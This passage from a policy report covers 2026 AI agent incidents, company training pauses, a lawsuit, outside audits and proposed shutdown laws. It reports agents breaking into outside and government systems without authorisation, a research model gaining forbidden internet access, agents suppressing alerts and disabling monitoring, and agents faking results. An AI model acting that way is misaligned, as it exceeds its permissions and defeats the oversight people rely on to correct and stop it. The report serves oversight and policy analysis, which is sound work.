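Other cases came to light much later. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the California Attorney General alleges in a complaint that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

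OpenAI began its broad review of past agent activity only after the Hugging Face incident, so that review could not have alerted the Australian government until weeks after the access took place. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A response plan could shorten such delays by requiring staff to search old logs on a fixed schedule.

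### The summer pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI had already improvised one smaller pause. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the usual pre-release tests had not caught and no published threshold covered, so OpenAI paused access to it and built new tests from the failures.

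The response to the Hugging Face breach was much broader. OpenAI first paused the use of its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. As OpenAI announced on 18 August, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

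Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests, other research and work on customer products were continuing when OpenAI announced the pause. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold.

The announcement gave no start or end date for the two-week pause. Even with leaked computing records, an outsider could not check them against the pause without first finding out when it was supposed to have happened. The Preparedness Framework did not call for a training pause after a break-in during a test, so there was no deadline or restart condition to check either. OpenAI said only that it wanted stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models act as intended, before going ahead with the largest run.

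OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. The company had publicly described several of the requirements, including stricter isolation and monitoring of all training that involved tools, but outsiders had no way to confirm that the run met them.

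OpenAI said the pause delayed its research and was very expensive. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the breach alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company of its size, and the lost research time probably mattered more.

### Astra and the published trigger

Astra is the best test of a trigger written in advance. On 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

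The framework requires a halt to development for a Critical model, but OpenAI's response was more selective. By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra met the stricter security requirements and continued, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. The company prioritized moving safety research into the new, more secure environments.

The order of events made the rule hard to check. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the largest run it had held back, which was for future versions of Astra. Four days later, on 1 September, it formally rated Astra Critical, the rating that requires a halt, and announced at the same time that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

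OpenAI acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof, as a cautious company should, and by September it had specified the safeguards. None of this shows that it broke its framework, but an auditor could not name a day on which the framework required all work on Astra to stop. A clearer clause would require work to stop once the company can no longer rule out the dangerous level, and would list the work that may continue, such as safety tests on isolated computers.

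### The September pause

OpenAI stopped its most advanced work again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start at 20 September.

Early press accounts gave different triggers for the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had acted in unexpected ways over the summer while searching federal websites. Press Trust of India connected the pause to the research model's escape on 20 September. It reported that OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would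 pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The two dates may therefore mark two steps of the same response.

OpenAI warned the federal agencies involved. In one case, AI agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to. The commission said the agents had not accessed any non-public information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

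OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This restart condition is very vague, because the managers who want to resume also decide when they are confident. OpenAI added that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. If so, it has good reason to agree on the restart conditions now rather than during the next emergency.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded in several ways. It then fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that it also barred internet access.

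According to the statement quoted in The Tribune, OpenAI concluded that agents had no easy way to get online without its monitors noticing. This is a fairly weak standard, because it allows hidden routes that are difficult to use and easy routes that the monitors can see. It is reasonable only if the monitoring works and staff act on it in time to stop the agent, and in June staff did not act on it.

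OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its standard for restarting, whatever that standard was. It had announced the pause within days, but it did not report the restart until 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. A rule requiring the company to publish its reasons before resuming training would have let critics object while the decision could still be changed.

The September pause seems to have affected only work inside the company. OpenAI said it was resuming reinforcement learning and "internal inference" (its own use of the models), which suggests that customers kept access to released models throughout.

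At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before such a release, so the decision fits the policy. But the framework sets no score for staying within authorised limits, and a management team under more commercial pressure could have judged the same results acceptable and released the model.

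### Anthropic's halts and a forced suspension

Anthropic had similar problems. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported the company's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, so the earliest case took about three months to become public.

In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, on 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

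These two positions may be compatible. Anthropic stopped particular tests and environments, while OpenAI stopped a whole kind of training on its latest models. A narrow stop may be the better response if the danger comes from one kind of test. Still, the later announcement weakens the suggestion that Anthropic's safeguards had made a pause unnecessary.

Anthropic's policy contains two promises to delay, but neither covers a break-in during testing. Anthropic's managers therefore had to decide for themselves what to stop and for how long, much as OpenAI's managers did.

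US export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, had also forced Anthropic to suspend two models from 12 June to 1 July. A capability threshold in a company's policy would not help predict such a stop, because it depends on a government's decision about who may have the technology.

For a customer, though, the effect is the same as in a safety shutdown. A hospital or power company that relies on a suspended model needs a substitute, whoever ordered the suspension. The fallback arrangements that O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 would have worked here too.

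### Drills and contingency plans

OpenAI already had a written AI Safety Incident Response Plan when the July breach happened. After the breach, it began adding the missing parts that staff had needed, including conditions for escalating a concern, a list of the teams that must respond, and clear authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. These are most of the items a complete shutdown clause must settle, and the company was still working them out in late August.

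The plan in OpenAI's technical report does not include a shutdown rehearsal. It commits the company to automated attacks on its own defences, and the exercise before the October restart was a large test of this kind. Such tests show whether an agent can get out and whether monitors notice, but not whether an engineer paged at 3 a.m. knows which runs to stop and has permission to stop them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised some form of shutdown rehearsal in their 2023 policies.

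A drill for the problems of July would take few resources. In a hypothetical version, an organiser picks a research model at random and orders its shutdown at 10 a.m. without warning. Staff stop every run and report when they have finished. A separate team then searches for copies that are still running, as OpenAI's staff did in the real incident when they found the last copy on 29 July. The company records the time of each step and the number of copies missed, and repeats the drill every three months so that an auditor could compare the results.

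Some of the response may soon need no staff. OpenAI describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal, which could make stopping faster. On 19 July, agents did serious damage in the hours between the alert and the first stop, and the company's new procedure still gives people half an hour to respond. But an automatic system would also stop legitimate work whenever it raised a false alarm, so staff may be tempted to make it less sensitive.

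Automatic shutdown also depends on an alarm that the agents cannot tamper with. According to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A shutdown that waits for an alert would fail in that situation. A safer design stops a run whenever its monitor goes silent, as some trains brake automatically if the driver stops responding.

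### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October 2026 and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

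Bonta also alleges that the company misled the public about its safety. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. The complaint accuses the company of poor security, stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

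OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said it had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

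Pusateri is right that the problem is common. Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their systems broke into places they should not have, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too. But this does not answer the more specific charge, reported by TheWrap, that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them. The most damaging evidence for that charge may be OpenAI's own account of late May and 27 June. The company can respond that the staff involved did not understand what they were seeing. That would help against a claim that it acted knowingly, but not against a claim that it was careless.

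The state bases its case on two broad grounds, California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community or a large number of people. It seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would owe $200,000 each. Their combined $400,000 would be less than half of the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation, though the court might count violations quite differently.

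The other remedies could matter far more. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order it to change its practices. An order to change practices could in principle impose rules that the company's own framework lacks, such as a deadline for stopping a run after a serious alert or a named officer who must approve a restart. OpenAI could not relax those rules by amending its policy, because only the court could change them.

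The suit may also affect how much developers reveal. Much of the evidence about the July response comes from reports OpenAI published voluntarily, and the figure of 80 also came from the company. METR's investigators wrote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A company that expects prosecutors to quote its reports may write shorter ones. The best remedy is to make such reports compulsory, so that a developer gains no legal advantage by staying silent. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

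## Outside review, 2025 to 2026: from invited testers to required audits

Researchers from METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI let them in. Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, as saying that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had done so with OpenAI's consent.

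Outsiders had worked on similar terms for years. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude early on, but later wrote that nobody should consider those tests audits. It described them as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight, partly because it had done all the work under a non-disclosure agreement.

In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring large AI developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the first such requirement in US law. In October Anthropic voluntarily gave METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk assessors had.

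### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer of a safety protocol can ask four questions, and a model evaluation helps with only two of them.

| Question | What the reviewer needs | What a model evaluation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text specific enough to check? | The complete protocol, including any thresholds the public can't see | Nothing |
| Did the company follow it? | Dated test results, decisions and amendments; interviews with staff | A test result that should have led to action |
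| Do the safeguards work? | Permission to attack the filters, monitors and access controls | A partial answer, if the testers try to defeat the safeguards |
| Can staff carry out a shutdown? | Timed drills, a list of running copies, the powers of the staff on duty | Nothing |

For example, the invented clause orders a full shutdown once the model completes 8 of 40 hacking tasks. Outside testers could report that the model had completed 9, but not whether anyone then shut it down in time.

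Evaluations are also limited evidence about a model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to know whether results meant much outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to several agents, the kind of system involved in the July breach. Models may also notice they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. Mallen still thought the findings could be very meaningful, and cited fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

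Reviewers have begun to test safeguards separately from models. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents now work too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the work in March 2026. In October it published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee also found new vulnerabilities.

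Those exercises can show whether an agent could evade a monitor, but not how staff would respond to an alert. The staff response was the weak point at OpenAI in June, when the alert worked but the on-call staff let the run continue.

Shutdown rehearsals have had the least attention. METR's list up to 5 November 2026 includes tests of models, attacks on monitoring systems and reviews of risk reports, but no shutdown drill. Of the four questions, the one about shutdown rehearsals may be the easiest for an outsider to answer, since a reviewer with access to the computing records could watch and time a drill without expertise in hacking or biology.

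### Two designs for reviewing a company

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, concentrates on whether a company followed its protocol. The paper distinguishes a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the protocol and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risks. An outsider needs both reviews to know whether the protocol protects anyone, because a company with very weak rules could pass a compliance review every year, and one with excellent rules could pass an adequacy review of their text and then ignore them.

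Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make companies more likely to keep their promises, and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also see drawbacks, including the price of the review, damage to the company's reputation, and the security risk of giving outsiders sensitive information. Practices from other industries could reduce these problems. When they wrote, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

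The paper leaves companies several choices and sets out options for each, from a minimal version to a comprehensive one:

- who conducts the review
- what information the reviewer may consider
- how the reviewer judges compliance
- what people outside the company learn about the result
- how a finding of noncompliance affects development and release
- when the reviews take place

The choice about noncompliance matters most for a shutdown trigger. If a reviewer finds in December that the company should have stopped a model in March, it is too late to enforce the original promise. The company needs a rule for what happens then, such as stopping the model until the failure is corrected, because otherwise the only consequence may be embarrassment.

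*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes broader audits. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first two differ in how much time and access auditors get.

| | AAL-1, limited assurance | AAL-2, moderate assurance |
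|---|---|---|
| Time | Typically a few weeks | At least several months |
| Subject | One system | One or more systems, and the company's practices |
| Access to models | Through an API, to several versions and settings | Some access to the internal workings of key systems; the ability to remove every safeguard |
| Access to the company | A little non-public information about that system and related decisions | Unredacted safety documents, decision records, records of computing use, past incidents, staff interviews |

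An auditor at the first level might confirm that the company ran a promised test before releasing one model. The second level suits a shutdown clause better. An auditor could use records of computing use to check whether a training run stopped, and decision records to check who gave the order and when. Outsiders had neither kind of record when OpenAI announced its two-week training pause in August.

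The two higher levels are stricter, and the highest involves continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Few companies would volunteer for that, but it is relevant to agreements between rivals, where each company has to trust the others to stop.

Some recent tests fall short even of the first level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra before the model's public release. SecureBio ended up with four days and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard SecureBio had adopted on the conditions evaluators should work under, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before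 a release. He expected the shortage of time to get worse.

### The audit in Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is an audit requirement.

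The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out that audit, though later amendments may have changed parts of it before Pritzker signed. Under the Senate's version, a large developer must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the text sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the report.

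The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff, test a model or watch a shutdown drill. An auditor could argue that some of this is necessary to judge the company's internal controls, but "materials" most naturally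 means documents.

**What the report contains.** The auditor must describe:

- whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power
- the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor used

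The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. The duty to assess senior staff's power matches the one in SB 1047.

The audit covers compliance only with the section of the Act that requires a company to publish and follow a framework. The 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents is in a separate section. The auditor would therefore check how the company followed its own incident response plan, but would not have to check whether it reported incidents to the state on time. Oddly, the text requires audits of incident reporting in any federal regime that companies might use as a substitute.

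The company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If those officials ask to see the report, they get access "with redactions", whereas SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General the full version. The Illinois text does not clearly entitle officials to unredacted reports, but it exempts any the state has from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

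Suppose an auditor finds that a company took seven hours to carry out a shutdown that its framework required within two. The company receives the report on 3 April 2028 and must publish a redacted copy by 3 May. It removes the seven-hour and two-hour figures, arguing that they would help an attacker, and describes the kind of information it has removed. The public learns that the company broke a rule about shutdowns, but not how badly. The state gets the same redacted copy. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million from the company for failing to follow its framework, or up to $3 million if it had broken the law before, but might have to go to court to see the missing figures.

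If the framework had promised only to stop the model "when appropriate", the auditor would probably have reported substantial compliance. The Senate text doesn't require a framework to state shutdown conditions or the auditor to judge whether the framework is clear. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 included that check.

The Act also sets no penalty for an auditor who lies, though SB 1047 tried to set one. A poor audit result does not by itself stop a company from training or selling a model. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That description is accurate for the promises a company chooses to state precisely.

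### Californian bills and the White House Accord

An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025 by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified would have had a legal defence against lawsuits over harm the model caused. NPR reports that Fathom, a nonprofit, has pushed for legislation to create such "independent verification organizations".

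The legal defence in SB 813 could persuade companies to accept reviews without being ordered to. But developers might want it enough to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers competing for their business might relax their standards. The scheme would therefore depend heavily on how closely the state supervised the certifiers.

AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits mandated by California law, and would have let people report auditors' misconduct. Since SB 53 does not require audits, AB 1405 alone would not have required frontier developers to be audited. In 2026, California also considered a proposal to license auditors.

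In July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed a federal bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Reuters (2026) reported that the Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. Accreditation would give officials some control over who may conduct the audits, whereas the Illinois text relies on general criteria.

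On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement. According to NPR, the companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

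The phrase is looser than the Illinois text because it lets a company choose an evaluator, who usually tests models, instead of an auditor, who checks records. Still, the promise to assess safety practices suggests that the review would cover more than model tests. NPR's account mentions no minimum access and no duty to publish the findings. At the Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord as unenforceable. Krishnan reports that Blumenthal objected to the description of the pledge as "morally binding" because companies could simply decide to stop being morally bound.

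NPR also reported that no law requires third-party evaluations or specifies how extensive they must be. That is consistent with Illinois's SB 315, which requires a compliance audit. An auditor could check whether a company kept a promise to have outsiders test its model, but the Senate text doesn't require the company to make one. The European code requires outside evaluation in most cases, but signing it is voluntary.

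### Evaluators inside the companies

Since 2025, companies have shown outside reviewers material that the public cannot see. METR (2025) reviewed the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage work inside the company. It obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

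This is a sensible answer to the problem of redaction, but it only works if the reviewer can publicly disagree. Readers still can't see the missing passages, but they know that someone outside the company has read them and accepted the reasons for removing them.

For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine private evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a right of approval over non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. That right may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but it gave each of them some influence over what evidence the public could see.

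In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators permanently inside AI companies. Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and assess whether they behave as intended. On 15 October it announced a more developed arrangement with METR. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

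Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

- At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- At the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
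- At the third tier, evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those of the second tier. METR was the only evaluator there in October.

Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. The company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

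This arrangement is far better than the non-disclosure agreements of METR's early tests. Its access also looks closer to the second level in *Frontier AI Auditing* than to the first. A METR employee who learned of a missed shutdown could probably find out what had happened from the people involved, while an Illinois auditor might have to rely on documents. But the arrangement covers METR's own assessments, and the published terms don't require METR to check each promise in Anthropic's policy.

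Anthropic compared the arrangement to permanent bank examiners, whom regulators place in the largest banks. METR has similar daily access but less authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR can only publish, and its role depends on Anthropic's continuing consent.

Publishing an outside review can still give readers something to compare with a company's own account, as it did in November 2026. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The group was probably METR, which published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report that day. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it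 had met its threshold for automated research, which a doubled pace of progress can trigger. The dates do not show that the outside finding caused the disclosure.

OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. Before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

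### Independence, standards and people

The objection that reviewers depend on the companies is well founded. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which supports his claim. If an evaluator refuses bad terms, the company can find another or release the model without an outside test.

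METR has tried to limit its financial dependence on AI companies. It says it accepts no funding from them and no donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not appear to need the companies' money.

METR does need AI companies' cooperation. It gets free use of models for its research, and it has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR recently adopted a policy on such conflicts. Worry about discouraging future invitations also influenced some wording in its report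 on the July breach.

These pressures exist even if no one threatens or pays METR, because an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure doesn't remove the incentive.

Accenture's conflict of interest is more conventional. Another part of the firm helps Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's sales. The two companies' press releases about the evaluation partnership did not address this conflict.

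It is unclear whether Accenture or METR could serve as an Illinois auditor, because the Senate text bars a "financial interest" without defining it. If the phrase means only owning shares, Accenture might qualify despite its business with Anthropic, which is the more serious conflict. If it includes any valuable commercial relationship, Accenture might be disqualified and METR's free use of models could raise a question too. That broader reading could exclude some of the few organisations able to do the work.

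A legal duty improves the auditor's position because the company has to give some auditor access. But the company still chooses the auditor, and the Senate text doesn't stop it from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. A state could assign auditors itself or require the company to explain publicly why it changed auditors.

Immature standards are a bigger problem for judging whether safety evidence is sufficient than for checking whether a developer kept its promises. There is no accepted standard for how much safety evidence is enough. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, said it was hard to tell at any given time whether evaluations were sufficient, and that transparency was "quite poor overall". But a compliance auditor can borrow methods from other fields, such as comparing independent logs and interviewing staff separately,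 so the Illinois requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" is workable when the promises are precise.

Few people are qualified to do this work. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported another source of distrust. Critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk.

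Compliance audits could draw on a wider pool of auditors, since much of the work resembles auditing in finance or computer security. A large accounting firm could hire a few AI specialists for the technical parts, which the Illinois competence rule roughly allows. But larger firms are more likely to have other business with AI companies, so using them to ease the shortage may make conflicts of interest more common.

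Each additional reviewer has to protect what the company reveals. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had obtained no sensitive information. Illinois's rules on copying and reading documents on site address part of this risk, but they make a long investigation harder.

The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an engineer may hesitate to describe a missed shutdown in front of a manager. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told legislators that they needed reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems. He urged companies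 and the federal government to publish more about capabilities, incidents and how well safeguards work.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. An annual audit would be too slow for these cases, because logs and people's memories are most useful in the first days after an incident.

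Arnold and Llerena's proposal would most directly address the need for a company's consent. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. If that body had existed in July, its investigators could have asked OpenAI for the records of the 27 June alert without waiting for the company to publish them.

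## Proposals of 2026 for government-ordered shutdowns

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave developers to decide when to stop a model, and neither law expressly lets an official overrule them. Several 2026 proposals would change that. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. Anthropic drafted a bill that would let a court decide instead. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended that California adopt a similar emergency power. None of these proposals was law by early December 2026.

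A shutdown order works only if the company can carry it out, so the proposals also cover what developers must build, write down or demonstrate in advance.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor H.R. 9917. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write rules for the companies it covers. Each company would have to keep the technical ability to:

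- stop a system from running for users
- cut off users' access
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

H.R. 9917 does not define "shut down" or mention training. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown included training, so H.R. 9917 is narrower as written, although the department might try to fill the gap through its rules.

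The bill would apply to systems developed with computing power that costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue test could miss a fast-growing newcomer. If a company launched its first model in January 2027 and earned $3 billion from it that year, the bill would not cover the company until 2028. The department could correct this when it makes its required annual update to the definitions.

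Under H.R. 9917, the department must consider requiring a graduated response, which the bill calls a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". A company might slow a system, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup. These measures would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk, before anything had gone wrong. Most of them also appear in the 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues. The bill does not require a company to write down its own shutdown conditions.

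The department's power to issue orders starts later, once a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million
- a system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
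- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission

Only the item on deaths and damage requires harm. The item on unintended goals has no minimum severity, so it might cover a coding agent that ignored an instruction to leave some files alone. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

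A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident had occurred. The bill sets no standard of proof for that determination. It also does not let the Secretary act on an alarming test result alone, because a test result is not an incident.

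A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar means.

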